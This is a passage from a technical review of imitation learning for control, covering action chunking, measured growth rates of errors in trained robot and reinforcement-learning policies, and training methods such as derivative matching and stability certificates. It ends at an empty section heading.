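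The spread is hard to maintain when the expert is good. A deterministic expert adds no randomness, so all the variation comes from the initial states, and a stable loop shrinks it. In the scalar example with k = 0.6, initial states spread over one unit lie within a thousandth of a unit after ten steps. L is then about a thousand times larger, so the theorem requires the on-expert error to be a thousand times smaller. Simchowitz and colleagues expect that it would be enough for the states to be well spread when pooled over all time steps, and that the argument extends to noisy data such as DART's, but they leave the details to future work.

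For linear systems the requirement is milder. Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, prove that cloning with a linear policy (plus a constant) is safe if the expert's loop is stable, its states vary in every direction over the whole run, and the cloning error is small enough. This works because a small error on varied data means the learned gains must be close to the expert's. If a scalar state has a variance of 0.01 around zero and the mean squared action error is 10⁻⁶, the learned gain can differ from the expert's by at most 0.01, so a loop with k = 0.6 would easily remain stable.

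### Corrections on the learner's own states

Xia and colleagues mainly study a system where demonstrations can miss a dangerous direction entirely. The Vlasov–Poisson equations describe a plasma, a gas of charged particles that move in the electric field they create. Small waves in the particle density can grow exponentially, which is a problem for fusion reactors. The expert applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own field. The particles then stream freely and mix, and the electric energy decays exponentially. But the expert needs to know how all the particles' positions and velocities are distributed, while real sensors measure only quantities such as density at a few points.

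Earlier the same year, in *Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) trained a policy on the recent history of such density readings. They proved that the energy under a cloned policy decays as it does under the expert, apart from the cloning error multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

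The later paper shows that low cloning error does not rule out such growth. In its example, exactly two waves are unstable, and the demonstrations contain only the first. The paper constructs a policy that cancels the first wave exactly and applies only a constant force of size ε to the second. On the expert's runs, this force is the policy's only error. In the policy's own runs, the second wave grows in proportion to ε e^(0.257t), doubling every 2.7 units of time. Making ε a thousand times smaller delays the instability by only about 27 units. The second wave corresponds to p in the linear example. The theorem concerns one constructed policy, so other policies with equally low cloning error may be stable.

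Measuring the error on the learner's own runs would expose this policy, because there the expert would cancel the growing second wave. Let ε now stand for the root of this online error, adjusted for the probability that the guarantee may fail. With high probability, the strength of the electric field stays below

C₁ e^(−C₂t) + C₁ ε^(1/2) (1 + t)⁹

for times up to a constant times ε^(−2/9). This is polynomial growth, but the ninth power makes the bound very loose. If C₁ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the second term exceeds 1 after about 2 units of time, whereas ε e^(0.257t) takes about 80. The polynomial improves on this exponential only when ε is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. The theorem therefore establishes a difference in the type of growth, and says little about how long a realistic controller would hold a plasma.

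The simulations are more informative on that point. The policies received 50 time steps of readings from four density sensors. One policy learned from 400 expert runs and another from 1,200. A third started from the first policy and added 800 runs from a single round of a DAgger-style method, for the same total of 1,200. The first two policies, which cloned the expert, eventually lost control, though the one trained on more data lost it later. The third kept the electric energy substantially lower for longer. The results are averages over ten runs with random initial phases, in a one-dimensional plasma where the simulator can compute the expert's correction for any state. In a real reactor, nobody could query this expert, because it needs information that the sensors do not provide.

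### Other explanations of chunking

Chunking may also help for reasons unrelated to fading errors. One is the policy's limited context. The demonstrator may act on information missing from the policy's latest observation, such as how long a pause has lasted. A memoryless policy may then stay paused indefinitely, while a chunk can carry the robot through the pause. Lazzati and colleagues consider this kind of behaviour, along with delayed conditioning, in which each action depends on an observation from several steps earlier.

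The tool-hanging experiment shows that limited context does not fully explain why longer chunks help. They helped even though the demonstrator was deterministic and memoryless and the learner saw the full state. For human demonstrations, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* acknowledges that chunks also prevent stalling after pauses.

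Delayed conditioning is harder to separate from stability. Suppose a policy acts at every step on a reading that is ℓ steps old. To copy a stable expert, it has to predict the expert's current action from the old state. The expert's loop has been shrinking differences in the meantime, so this prediction need change by at most L C ρ^ℓ per unit of difference in the old state. If the dynamics are also stable without feedback, they turn lasting action differences into state differences at most C / (1 − ρ) times as large. Errors therefore die out if

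L C² ρ^ℓ / (1 − ρ) < 1

A long enough delay satisfies this condition for the same reason that a long enough chunk works. Park and Levine cite a result in which a policy given old readings did as well as one with chunks. This counts against blaming compounding errors on the number of decisions, but is compatible with the stability account.

An experiment could test whether stability or limited context is the main cause by varying how quickly disturbances fade and how long the demonstrators pause. If stability is the main cause, slower fading should require longer chunks; raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the length in the formula. The best chunk length should instead depend on the length of the pauses if limited context is the main cause. Giving the policy a long history while it still acts one step at a time would be a less decisive test. If the policy failed, that would be evidence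 against limited context, but if it succeeded, it might have used the history to identify the dynamics.

The accounts also differ when the system is unstable without control and the demonstrator relies on memory: chunks should help according to the limited-context account but do harm according to the stability account. The HalfCheetah test included the instability but not the memory. Its demonstrator was a trained policy without memory, so the limited-context account gave no reason to expect chunks to help.

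## Are trained policies stable when measured?

Stability conditions cover every pair of trajectories, but an experiment can compare only some of them. Two studies have made such comparisons for trained policies in simulation. Goyal measured what happens after one wrong action in manipulation tasks, and Young and Pugeault measured the Lyapunov exponents of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Errors grew more often than they shrank in both studies, although in most of the states Goyal tested they neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank.

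### Measuring a growth rate

The basic method is to run a simulation twice from the same saved state, with a small change to one run, and record the distance between the runs at each step. If the distance grows or shrinks by a constant factor each step, its logarithm follows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate λ. A slope of 0.05 means the distance grows by about 5% per step.

The simplest estimate uses only the first and last distances. Fitting a line to all the steps makes the estimate less dependent on the last distance. Neither method works over long runs if the distance reaches its limit early, so Young and Pugeault use periodic resets. The perturbation, which they set to 0.0001, must also be large enough to stand out from the computer's rounding errors.

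Measuring policies that sample their actions requires one more precaution, because two runs from the same state diverge even without a perturbation. Goyal gives both runs the same random numbers, so that any remaining difference comes from the perturbation.

### One wrong action in twelve tasks

Goyal used twelve simulated tasks from the collections robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa, ranging from lifting a block to hanging a tool and opening a kitchen drawer. At each tested state, Goyal added random noise to the part of one action that moves the robot's hand, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. For most tasks, the noise was as large as the trained policy's typical prediction error, so it represents a mistake the policy might make. Goyal calculated the average growth rate and its standard error from eight disturbed runs per state.

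A state counts as stable or unstable only if its rate passes two tests. The rate must be far enough from zero to matter, and it must be at least 2.365 standard errors from zero, the usual 95% cut-off for eight runs. All other states fall into a "deadband". On most tasks, at least 90% of the states that pass the first test over 24 steps also pass the second, so states fall into the deadband mainly because their rates are small rather than uncertain.

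The table shows the results for some of the human or generated demonstrations, in percent. The remaining states are in the deadband.

| Task | Stable over 24 steps | Unstable over 24 steps | Stable over 8 steps | Unstable over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Moving a can | 2.9 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 |
| Hanging a tool | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Making coffee | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
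| Opening a cabinet | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 74.4 |

Across tasks, 0% to 5.5% of states were stable over 24 steps and 3.2% to 31.3% were unstable. The median growth rate per step was positive on every task but usually small. It was 0.009 on the can task, or 24% growth over 24 steps, and 0.026 on the tool-hanging task, or 87%. Medians were similar for states in the demonstrations and states the trained policies reached on their own, so the growth is not limited to the demonstrators' states.

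Goyal gives the minimum rate as ln(2)/K for a window of K steps, which would mean a doubling or halving within the window, but the published counts do not fit this. On the lifting demonstrations, a quarter of the rates over 24 steps are above 0.035, but only 22% of states pass the first test, so the minimum cannot have been ln(2)/24, or 0.029. A minimum of ln(2)/16, or 0.043, fits the counts for both the 8-step and 24-step windows. With that minimum, "unstable" means at least 2.8-fold growth over 24 steps but only 1.4-fold growth over 8, and a state in the deadband over 24 steps may have declined by up to 65% or grown up to 2.8-fold.

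### Why the window matters

The same error can look unstable over 8 steps but not over 24. Suppose a wrong action shifts the arm's target by 1 cm, and the arm covers half the remaining distance at each step. The deviation is 0.5 cm after one step and 0.75 cm after two, and it levels off at 1 cm. A line fitted to the logarithm of the deviation has a slope of 0.079 over the first 8 steps and 0.012 over the first 24. With a threshold of 0.043, this state counts as unstable in the short window, even though the deviation levels off, and falls in the deadband in the long one.

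The measured rates on the lifting task are similar. The median was 0.090 over 8 steps in chunks the policy had planned, and between 0.015 and 0.019 over 24 steps in recorded runs. Much of the short-window "instability" may therefore be the arm carrying out the wrong command.

That can't explain every state. On the lifting demonstrations, one state in twenty had a rate above 0.184 over 24 steps, or more than roughly 80-fold growth. This could happen when a grasp succeeds in one run and misses in the other, so that the block rises in only one of them.

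Part of the gap between the windows comes from the fixed threshold. If the threshold were ln(2)/K instead, more than a quarter of the lifting demonstrations would pass the first test over 24 steps. In the policy's own chunks, only about half the states would pass over 8 steps, compared with 86% under the fixed threshold. Stable states remain rare in either window, so that finding is more reliable than any particular share of unstable states.

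### Does replanning shrink the error?

Replay shows how an error affects the system when the policy cannot react to it. Goyal also measured the closed loop, in which the policy chooses a new action from the latest observation at every step after the wrong action. Both closed-loop runs have to use the policy, because if one replayed the demonstrator's actions, the measured distance between them would include the difference between the policy and the demonstrator.

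Only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable under replanning, while hundreds did not. Hardly any states went from unstable under replay to stable under replanning. Many moved into the deadband instead, so replanning often stopped the clear growth but seldom reversed it. The scarcity of stable states is more surprising under replanning than under replay, because an arm that receives relative commands, such as "move 1 cm left", would not be expected to correct an earlier displacement until the policy takes a new reading.

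The comparison has two weaknesses. For the robomimic and MimicGen policies, which plan eight actions at a time, the replay rates cover 8 steps and the replanning rates cover 24, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the longer window. These policies also normally execute several actions before observing again, and Park and Levine found that replanning at every step can make such policies much worse. Their stability in normal use may therefore lie between the two measurements or outside both.

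Goyal attributes the lack of correction to demonstrations that contain few recoveries from mistakes. *RoboRecover* (2026) supports this indirectly. It started policies from states where an earlier run had gone off course, and every policy succeeded less often than it did from the normal initial state. Some of those states may be harder even for a policy that corrects errors well.

### Is there one contraction rate?

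Exponential incremental stability requires constants C and ρ that hold at every state, and the theorem on chunk length relies on these constants. Goyal concludes that the measurements do not support a single contraction rate, even within one task. On the lifting demonstrations, the middle 90% of rates range from −0.012 to 0.184.

Varying rates are consistent with the theory. The definition sets only an upper limit, so errors may fade faster in some states than in others, and C allows temporary growth. A system with C = 1 and ρ = 0.99 would shrink an error by only 21% in 24 steps, which falls in the deadband. However, the measurements are evidence against fast decay. With ρ = 0.9 and a small C, an error would shrink to 8% of its size in 24 steps, so most states should be stable, but almost none are. The theorem remains correct, but its assumption does not appear to describe these tasks well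 enough to explain why chunks help in them.

The result may also depend on how a policy expresses its actions. If each action is an absolute target position, the next target largely overrides an earlier wrong one, and errors can fade without any new reading. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for such a difference from tests that rotated the frame in which a simulated robot carries out its commands by 2 to 25 degrees. X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses, succeeded in 96.8% of runs, close to its normal 97.6%. The other seven models tested on all the task sets averaged between 46% and 78%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in many ways besides command format.

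The amount of error a policy can tolerate also depends on the task. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) added noise to the actions of trained policies in three simulated collections. Success began to fall at different noise levels in different tasks, so no single limit on harmless action error applies to all of them.

If growth depends on the state, a robot might be able to recognise risky states in advance. Goyal trained a network to do this from camera images and the robot's joint and hand readings. Given one stable and one unstable state from the demonstrations or the policy's runs, the network ranked them correctly 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. It was much worse at predicting the growth rate. The test also left out the deadband, where most states are, which made the test easier than the decision a robot would face.

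### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Young and Pugeault studied seven standard simulated control tasks. In the three simplest, the policy moves a point to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, or a cheetah has to run. They trained three policies per task with each of three methods. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model that predicts the future.

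To estimate the exponents, they placed one perturbed copy of the system next to the original for each coordinate of the state, or 18 copies for the walker. The perturbations would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth if left alone, so the method also makes them perpendicular to each other again at each reset. Their average logarithmic growth between resets gives all the exponents. Each estimate used 1,000 steps from each of 20 initial states.

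With no actions, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so small differences neither grew nor faded exponentially. SAC and TD3 made the three simple tasks stable, but Dreamer V3 had positive exponents even on those tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which Young and Pugeault classify as chaos.

The values for Dreamer V3 show how much the growth rates differ. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

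| Task | Largest exponent | Steps for an error to double | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | 21 | 870 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.025 | 28 | 979 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.015 | 47 | 781 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 4 | 973 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 4 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 5 | 646 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 21 | 738 |

At the walking rate, an error of 0.0001 takes 57 steps to grow to 1. Young and Pugeault's demonstration with SAC is consistent with that rate. They ran the same walking policy from states that differed only in torso angle, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards. The policy and the simulator were both deterministic, so only the change in angle could have caused the difference.

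If a walker's policy ignores its horizontal position, the best exponent it can achieve is zero. Horizontal position is part of the state, so a walker that starts 1 cm ahead of an identical one stays 1 cm ahead even with a perfect gait. A negative exponent is a reasonable goal for a pole on a cart, which should come to rest in one place, but a test for walking should ignore such harmless shifts. These shifts cannot explain the positive exponents, because a constant shift does not grow.

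Training can also produce stable behaviour. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with an internal memory to solve mazes and play video games. The researchers disturbed the policies after their behaviour had settled, then tracked the game and the memory together for 1,000 steps. The growth rates of the disturbances were mostly negative, whereas untrained networks had positive ones.

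Stability is easier to reach in that setting than in walking. The policies play many episodes in a row, and the game resets between episodes, which removes any difference in position. Moves in a grid maze are also discrete, so a tiny change in memory may not change any action. Li and colleagues average the logarithm of the growth at each step without resizing the perturbation. The intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the first and last, so their method can detect lasting contraction but gives little information about growth along the way.

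### Steady rewards on unpredictable paths

Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of 1,000 for balancing the pole, although its exponent was positive. Young and Pugeault observed that the system kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling in one state. They also measured exponents for the sequence of rewards, and these were negative on all three simple tasks, so the reward was not hard to predict even though the cart's exact position was.

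One explanation is that a reward reduces many coordinates to one number. If the reward is constant across a region, differences between states in that region don't affect it, whereas if it varied smoothly there, small differences in reward would normally grow at the same rate as the differences in state.

Averaging can stabilise the total reward even when individual rewards are unpredictable. In the logistic map with r = 4, for example, nearby runs soon become unrelated. If the reward at each step is the state itself, the total over 1,000 steps is about 500, with a standard deviation of 11 across runs, so the totals usually differ by only a few percent.

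Neither effect fully protected the walker. The reward exponents were also positive on the walker and cheetah tasks. When Young and Pugeault moved the initial state of a walking policy by different small amounts in one direction, some runs earned far less than others. The policy still did well on average, so an average over many runs would hide these differences. They probably arise because stumbles are rare but lose a lot of reward, and a tiny difference in the initial state can determine whether one happens.

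A success rate can also hide changes in behaviour. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) examined only the successful runs of three vision-language-action models in simulation. It used disturbances from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test suite on which such models were most fragile when the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position changed. On one set of tasks with a moved camera, the models π0.5 and VLANeXt had similar success rates, 69.7% and 68.0%. But π0.5's successful runs took 22.5% longer than without the disturbance and its gripper moved 37.8% more, compared with increases of 4.2% and 2.5% for VLANeXt. In one of π0.5's successful runs, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

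Successful runs can also look more consistent when a policy gets worse. On another set of tasks, the spread in π0.5's gripper movement among successful runs fell by 28% when the lighting changed. Higham and colleagues suggest that runs that previously recovered from a bad grasp may now fail and so drop out of the comparison. Their figures compare groups of runs rather than matched pairs, so they show that behaviour changed but give no growth rate.

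### Repeated errors and wrong readings

Both main studies follow a single disturbance. In practice a policy makes an error at every step, so even a state in the deadband can be a problem if the deviations add up. If each error leaves a lasting deviation of 1 mm, 24 errors in the same direction add up to 24 mm, while 24 independent errors in random directions would typically add up to about 5 mm. Goyal notes that whether errors from successive chunks accumulate in this way cannot be determined from the measurements.

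Neither study measured how a deviation grows when only the reading is wrong. Goyal changed an action, and Young and Pugeault moved the simulated body when they estimated the exponents. Testing input and process stability would require running the policy on slightly wrong readings and then checking whether the resulting trajectory also tolerates small changes in the actions.

Measuring a policy's reaction only on recorded states can underestimate its reaction in closed loop. Among Malili's policies trained on noisy object positions, eight of the simpler neural networks responded more strongly to a constant offset in closed loop than on recorded states. The difference was 0.20 to 0.53, where 1 is the full response of a policy trained on clean readings. Each action moved the robot, and the policy then used the robot's new position as further evidence of where the object was.

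### Physical robots and large models

Goyal's RoboCasa results come closest to a growth rate for a large vision-language-action model. Goyal replayed the chunks planned by GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, and found that 0.8% to 4.6% of states were stable over 24 steps and 6.6% to 13.8% were unstable. Test errors on these tasks were about two to five times as large as on most of the others. Large errors have less room to grow before they reach their limit, which may have lowered the rates.

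For physical robots, the evidence consists of outcomes. A simulator can restore a state exactly, but nobody can do the same with a real arm, a soft ball and the lighting. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) used a low-cost arm that had to put a ball in a basket, and tested the same trained policies twice on the same ten arrangements of the objects. The outcome changed between success and failure in 40 of 120 cases. About 44 changes would be expected if every run were an independent draw at the policy's average success rate.

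This could be due to sensitivity to tiny differences in the setup, or to randomness in the retested policies, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, which both generate their actions partly at random. Separating the causes would require repeating runs with the same random numbers, and then with small, deliberate displacements.

*RobustVLA* (2025) added errors to the actions of real robots. Small deviations caused large failures later in the task, and the standard models often could not recover after a single wrong action. This agrees with Goyal's simulations, where correction was rare. However, a failed task does not show how fast the error grew, or whether it grew at all, since a constant displacement of a few millimetres can be enough to miss a grasp.

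Success under noisy readings is not evidence of stability either if the policy ignores those readings. Cui and colleagues added noise to the arm pose reported to eight vision-language-action models, and at the middle noise level the models' average success rate was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without noise. For one model, they instead added the noise to the low-level controller's estimate of the arm's state, which made the arm move wrongly. An error of 2 cm cut success from 96% to 47%. The models apparently located the arm with their cameras, so the noise in the reported pose was not a significant input perturbation.

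In LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, noisy pose readings cut success sharply. The two studies tested different models and defined noise differently, so the disagreement may come from how much each model relies on the reported pose. Measuring how fast deviations grow after a wrong action would allow a fairer comparison, because that rate does not depend on whether the policy responded to the original sensor error.

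## Can training make a policy's trajectories stable?

Noise injection and DAgger change the data, and action chunks change how often a policy observes the state. Other methods change the training objective or the set of policies that training may return. These methods need information beyond the recorded states and actions to establish stability, because two systems that need different policies can produce identical demonstrations.

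| Method | Extra information | What the theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the expert's derivatives | The expert's reaction to small changes of state | A bound on the deviation, if the expert's closed loop is stable |
| Allowing only stable closed loops | The dynamics, and usually a Lyapunov function | A bound on the deviation, if the constraint holds everywhere |
| Certifying the policy during training | A linear model of the machine | Stability around a rest point of the model |
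| Penalising divergence | A model learned from the policy's own runs | No guarantee |

### Matching the expert's derivatives

*TaSIL* (Taylor Series Imitation Learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. In the first-order version, the loss on a demonstration is the largest error in the action plus the largest error in K, the matrix of partial derivatives. In the first linear system, K contains the expert's responses to p, −1.4 and 0.6, even at states where p is zero. The demonstrations alone did not determine these two numbers, but the learner can get them from K without a model of the dynamics.

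A simplified version of the argument shows why this controls errors away from the data. Let ε₀ be the largest action error on the expert's trajectory, and ε₁ the largest error in the derivatives there. Let M bound the second derivatives of both policies. At a distance Γ from the expert's trajectory, Taylor's theorem limits the difference between the two policies' actions to

ε₀ + ε₁ Γ + M Γ²

Suppose the expert's closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable, and let G = C / (1 − ρ). Action errors of at most r then move the trajectory by at most G r. The difficulty is that the action errors depend on the deviation, which depends on the action errors. To get around this, assume that the deviation has stayed below 2Gε₀ so far. At the next step it is at most

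G ε₀ (1 + 2 G ε₁ + 4 G² M ε₀)

This is again at most 2Gε₀ if ε₁ ≤ 1/(4G) and ε₀ ≤ 1/(8G²M). The bound therefore holds at every step, whatever the horizon.

In the scalar example with an expert gain of 0.6, G is 2. With M = 1, the argument holds for a derivative error ε₁ of up to 0.125 and an action error ε₀ of up to 0.031. Both policies in that example are linear, so M is zero and the argument only requires ε₁ < 1/G = 0.5. Behaviour cloning does not enforce this limit because it controls only ε₀. The learned gain of 0.05 has a derivative error of 0.55, just over the limit, and its closed loop is unstable.

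Matching first derivatives is not always enough. Suppose action errors of size r can move the expert's trajectory by a constant times r^ν. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a bound on the deviation if the learner matches all derivatives up to an order p with p + 1 > 1/ν. For ν above 1, matching the actions is sufficient. Such systems are unusual, because ν cannot exceed 1 if a small action error has a proportional effect on the next state. Ordinary stable loops have ν = 1 and need first derivatives. The cubic system, in which the influence of the past fades slowly, has ν = 1/3 and needs third derivatives. A simulated walker with 17 state coordinates and 6 motor commands has 5,814 distinct third derivatives to match at every recorded state, compared with 102 first derivatives.

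Weaker stability also requires more demonstrations. If the expert belongs to the learner's policy class, the number needed for a deviation of ε with failure probability δ is roughly proportional to ε^(−1/ν)/δ. Halving the deviation takes twice as many demonstrations for ν = 1 and eight times as many for ν = 1/3.

The theory predicts thresholds of ν = 1 for matching actions alone, 1/2 for also matching first derivatives, and 1/3 for matching second derivatives as well. In an experiment on a ten-dimensional system with adjustable ν, performance began to deteriorate around these values.

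On four simulated walking and running tasks, first-derivative matching also made behaviour cloning, DAgger and DART more sample-efficient. Behaviour cloning with derivatives nearly matched or exceeded ordinary DAgger and DART in every environment. The theorem does not explain these results, because it requires smooth policies and the experts were networks with discontinuous derivatives. The experts were also trained with Soft Actor-Critic, and Young and Pugeault measured positive Lyapunov exponents for policies trained that way on similar tasks. A perfect copy of an expert with a positive exponent would amplify errors just as the expert does, so derivative matching can make a policy stable only if the expert is stable.

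The main practical obstacle is getting the derivatives. If the expert is a neural network, software can compute them. Otherwise the learner can query the expert at a slightly displaced state and divide the change in action by the displacement. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, one random displacement of length 0.01 per recorded state worked as well as exact derivatives. Results on Humanoid (376 observed coordinates) and Ant (111) improved as the number of displacements rose to 50. Getting actions at displaced states is easy with a network but very hard with a person guiding an arm. If each recorded action is off by up to 0.001, a displacement of 0.01 can give a derivative that is wrong by 0.2, more than the 0.125 allowed in the example.

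### Derivatives under disturbances

Wind or an unexpected load can push a machine off the expert's trajectory even when the policy copies the expert perfectly. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) extends derivative matching to this case. The method trains on the worst distribution of states within a root-mean-square distance R of each recorded state. The expert's actions at these displaced states are unknown, so the method extrapolates them from the recorded action and its derivatives.

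The extrapolation holds the learner close to the expert's tangent throughout a neighbourhood, which limits how sharply the learner can curve there. It adds no new information about the expert. If the expert curves, the target is wrong by up to M R²/2, so a larger R trades accuracy for robustness.

The policy runs with an adaptive controller, which compares the measured state with a linear model's prediction, treats the difference as a disturbance, and subtracts a smoothed estimate of it from the action. Under suitable assumptions, the controller keeps the distribution of states within a known distance of the undisturbed distribution, and R should be set from that distance. But the distance depends on the learned policy, which itself depends on R. The calculation also requires the undisturbed closed loop to be contracting. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose R empirically, so the trained policy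 has no guarantee.

A further penalty applies when the predicted next state is too close to a forbidden region. For a permitted risk of 5% and two straight boundaries, the required margin is 6.3 R, so if the uncertainty R were 1 cm, the drone would have to stay more than 6 cm away to avoid the penalty.

In simulation, a drone had to fly a circle that just touched the edge of the permitted region. The learner received ten expert trajectories. A policy trained with ordinary derivative matching reproduced the circle in still conditions but drifted under disturbances. The adaptive controller brought the drone closer to the circle again, but the drone still strayed into the forbidden region. Only the full method kept it out, by making it leave the circle near the boundary. The full method added both worst-case matching and the safety penalty, so the simulation doesn't show how much the worst-case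 matching contributed. A conventional feedback controller also stabilised the drone throughout, and the learned policy only moved that controller's target.

### Allowing only stable closed loops

Tu and colleagues restrict the learner to policies whose closed loop is incrementally gain stable, with the same constants as the expert's. Without this restriction, the errors that matter are those on states the learner visits. With it, the expert's run can be treated as a run of the learned closed loop with input perturbations π\*(x) − π(x), where π\* is the expert and π is the learned policy. These errors are on the expert's states, where behaviour cloning measures them. For exponential stability, the learner's deviation from the expert's run is at most G times the largest of these errors, with no condition on derivatives or curvature.

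Without the stability constraint, a policy can fit all the demonstrations and still make large errors. In one example, deviations in two coordinates of a system double at every step unless the policy acts, and the expert removes both in one step. Nearly all runs start with a deviation in the first coordinate only, but a fraction 1/n start with one in the second, where n is the number of demonstrations. For large n, there is about a 37% chance that no demonstration starts with a deviation in the second coordinate. A policy that corrects only the first coordinate then fits the data perfectly. Over a horizon H, its expected total action error is at least 4(2^H − 1)/n, which is about 4,200 for 1,000 demonstrations and only 20 steps. The constraint excludes this policy because it requires a gain between 1 and 3 in the second coordinate as well. But to apply the constraint, the learner has to know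 that deviations in the second coordinate double.

The strength of the expert's stability determines how many demonstrations are enough. Let a be the exponent in incremental gain stability, which is 1 for contracting systems and larger for slower decay. For a policy with q parameters and a permitted total action error of ε over the learned policy's run, the sufficient number is of order

q H^(2a − 2/a) ε^(−2a)

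| Exponent a | Increase in demonstrations if the horizon doubles | Increase if the permitted error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 2 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 | 40-fold | 64-fold |

The number of demonstrations grows more slowly than the horizon as long as a is below about 1.28. The numbers in the table are upper bounds, so a system with a = 3 may need far fewer demonstrations than listed.

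The complete independence from the horizon at a = 1 comes partly from Tu and colleagues' assumptions that the system can rest at zero and that every candidate policy chooses zero action there. A contracting expert brings each run quickly towards zero, where all the policies agree, so later steps add almost no error. A robot that has to keep moving can make new errors at every step.

The constraint is hard to enforce because a Lyapunov function has to decrease at every pair of states in the region, and training can check only some of them. Tu and colleagues therefore tested a penalty in place of a strict constraint, using a ten-dimensional version of the slowly forgetting system with 250 demonstrations and a horizon of 100. For a = 2, the penalty reduced the median distance between the final states of the cloned policy and the expert from 0.34 to 0.15. For a = 6, it reduced the distance only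 from 2.07 to 1.90. Even for a = 2, the penalty did not reduce the average action error along the trajectory, which was 13.2 without it and 13.8 with it.

They also compared training with and without a Lyapunov constraint on an unstable linear system, using a DAgger-like method. The constraint helped noticeably only when the expert was close to instability and data were scarce. They concluded that explicit constraints seem unnecessary in practice and left them out of their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot. That conclusion may not carry over to plain behaviour cloning, which, unlike the DAgger-like method, has no data from the policy's own runs. On the same linear system, a cloned policy trained on 200 demonstrations from the most robust of the three experts still finished a median distance of 504 from its target.

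The experiments with the four-legged robot support the link between stability and ease of learning. The robot walked sideways for up to 1,000 steps while random forces pushed it. Higher speeds made the expert's closed loop less stable, and every learner then deviated more from the expert and fell sooner. More demonstrations reduced the cloned policy's error at 0.2 metres per second but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

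### Certificates for neural policies

A certificate is a calculation that proves stability for one set of network weights. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build one into the training of a steering policy for a small car. The expert is a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again. The learner is a network with two layers of 32 units.

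The certificate needs a linear model of the car and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. It represents the network's nonlinearity by one property of its units, which is that when a unit's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input. V must decrease for any units with this property. To check this, the calculation combines the car model, the network weights, P and one positive multiplier per unit in a single symmetric matrix. If the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is negative, the closed loop is stable, and the eigenvalue's distance below zero is the margin.

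The training loss includes the negative logarithm of the margin, which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If an update still produces a policy without a certificate, a projection step searches for the nearest weights that have one. This search is not convex, because the weights multiply P, so it may fail to find a certified policy even if one exists. The new policy must have a certificate before it drives the car to gather states for the next round of DAgger.

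Vu and colleagues conclude that the car's error converges to zero, but a valid certificate of this kind would also prove exponential incremental stability for the model. The property of the units concerns changes in input, so the same calculation applies to the difference between two trajectories.

However, the condition as published cannot hold for the published car model. It has to cover units whose output doesn't change, which amounts to a policy that does not react, so the car would have to return to the path without steering. In the model, a car driving parallel to a straight path and 5 cm to one side of it stays at that distance. V does not decrease, so the largest eigenvalue can't be negative. Vu and colleagues nevertheless report negative eigenvalues for all six of their policies. Either the calculation used a different model or a tighter property of the units than the paper describes,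 or the values are wrong. The certificate also assumes that the policy takes four inputs, including the rates at which the lateral and heading errors change, but the network on the car takes eight, and those two rates are not among them.

A tighter property could fix the first problem. The units compute tanh, whose slope is at least 0.42 for inputs between −1 and 1. A certificate that used this minimum slope could exclude the unresponsive policy, but it would hold only where the units' inputs stay in that range.

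The driving results are good, whatever the status of the certificates. The root-mean-square distance from the path was 5.65 cm for the cloned policy, 4.66 cm after DAgger, 3.88 cm for the full method and 4.15 cm for the expert. The full method also uses a different imitation loss, which scores each of the learner's actions by evaluating the expert's objective on the best plan that remains after that action. Two equally large steering errors can then count differently, for example if only one of them comes near a steering limit. The cloned policy after DAgger copied the expert's steering most accurately, but it did not follow the path best.

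These results do not show that certification improved the driving. By the reported figures, even the plain cloned policy had a certificate, so the comparison includes no final policy that certification would have rejected. The expert also took over during data gathering whenever the car violated preset safety conditions, which protected the car with or without a certificate. The policy with the new loss and the stability term, but without DAgger, steered less smoothly than the cloned policy. It changed its steering by 7.7 degrees per step, compared with 0.6 for the cloned policy and 6.4 for the expert. Adding DAgger reduced this to 2.0.

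### Penalising divergence

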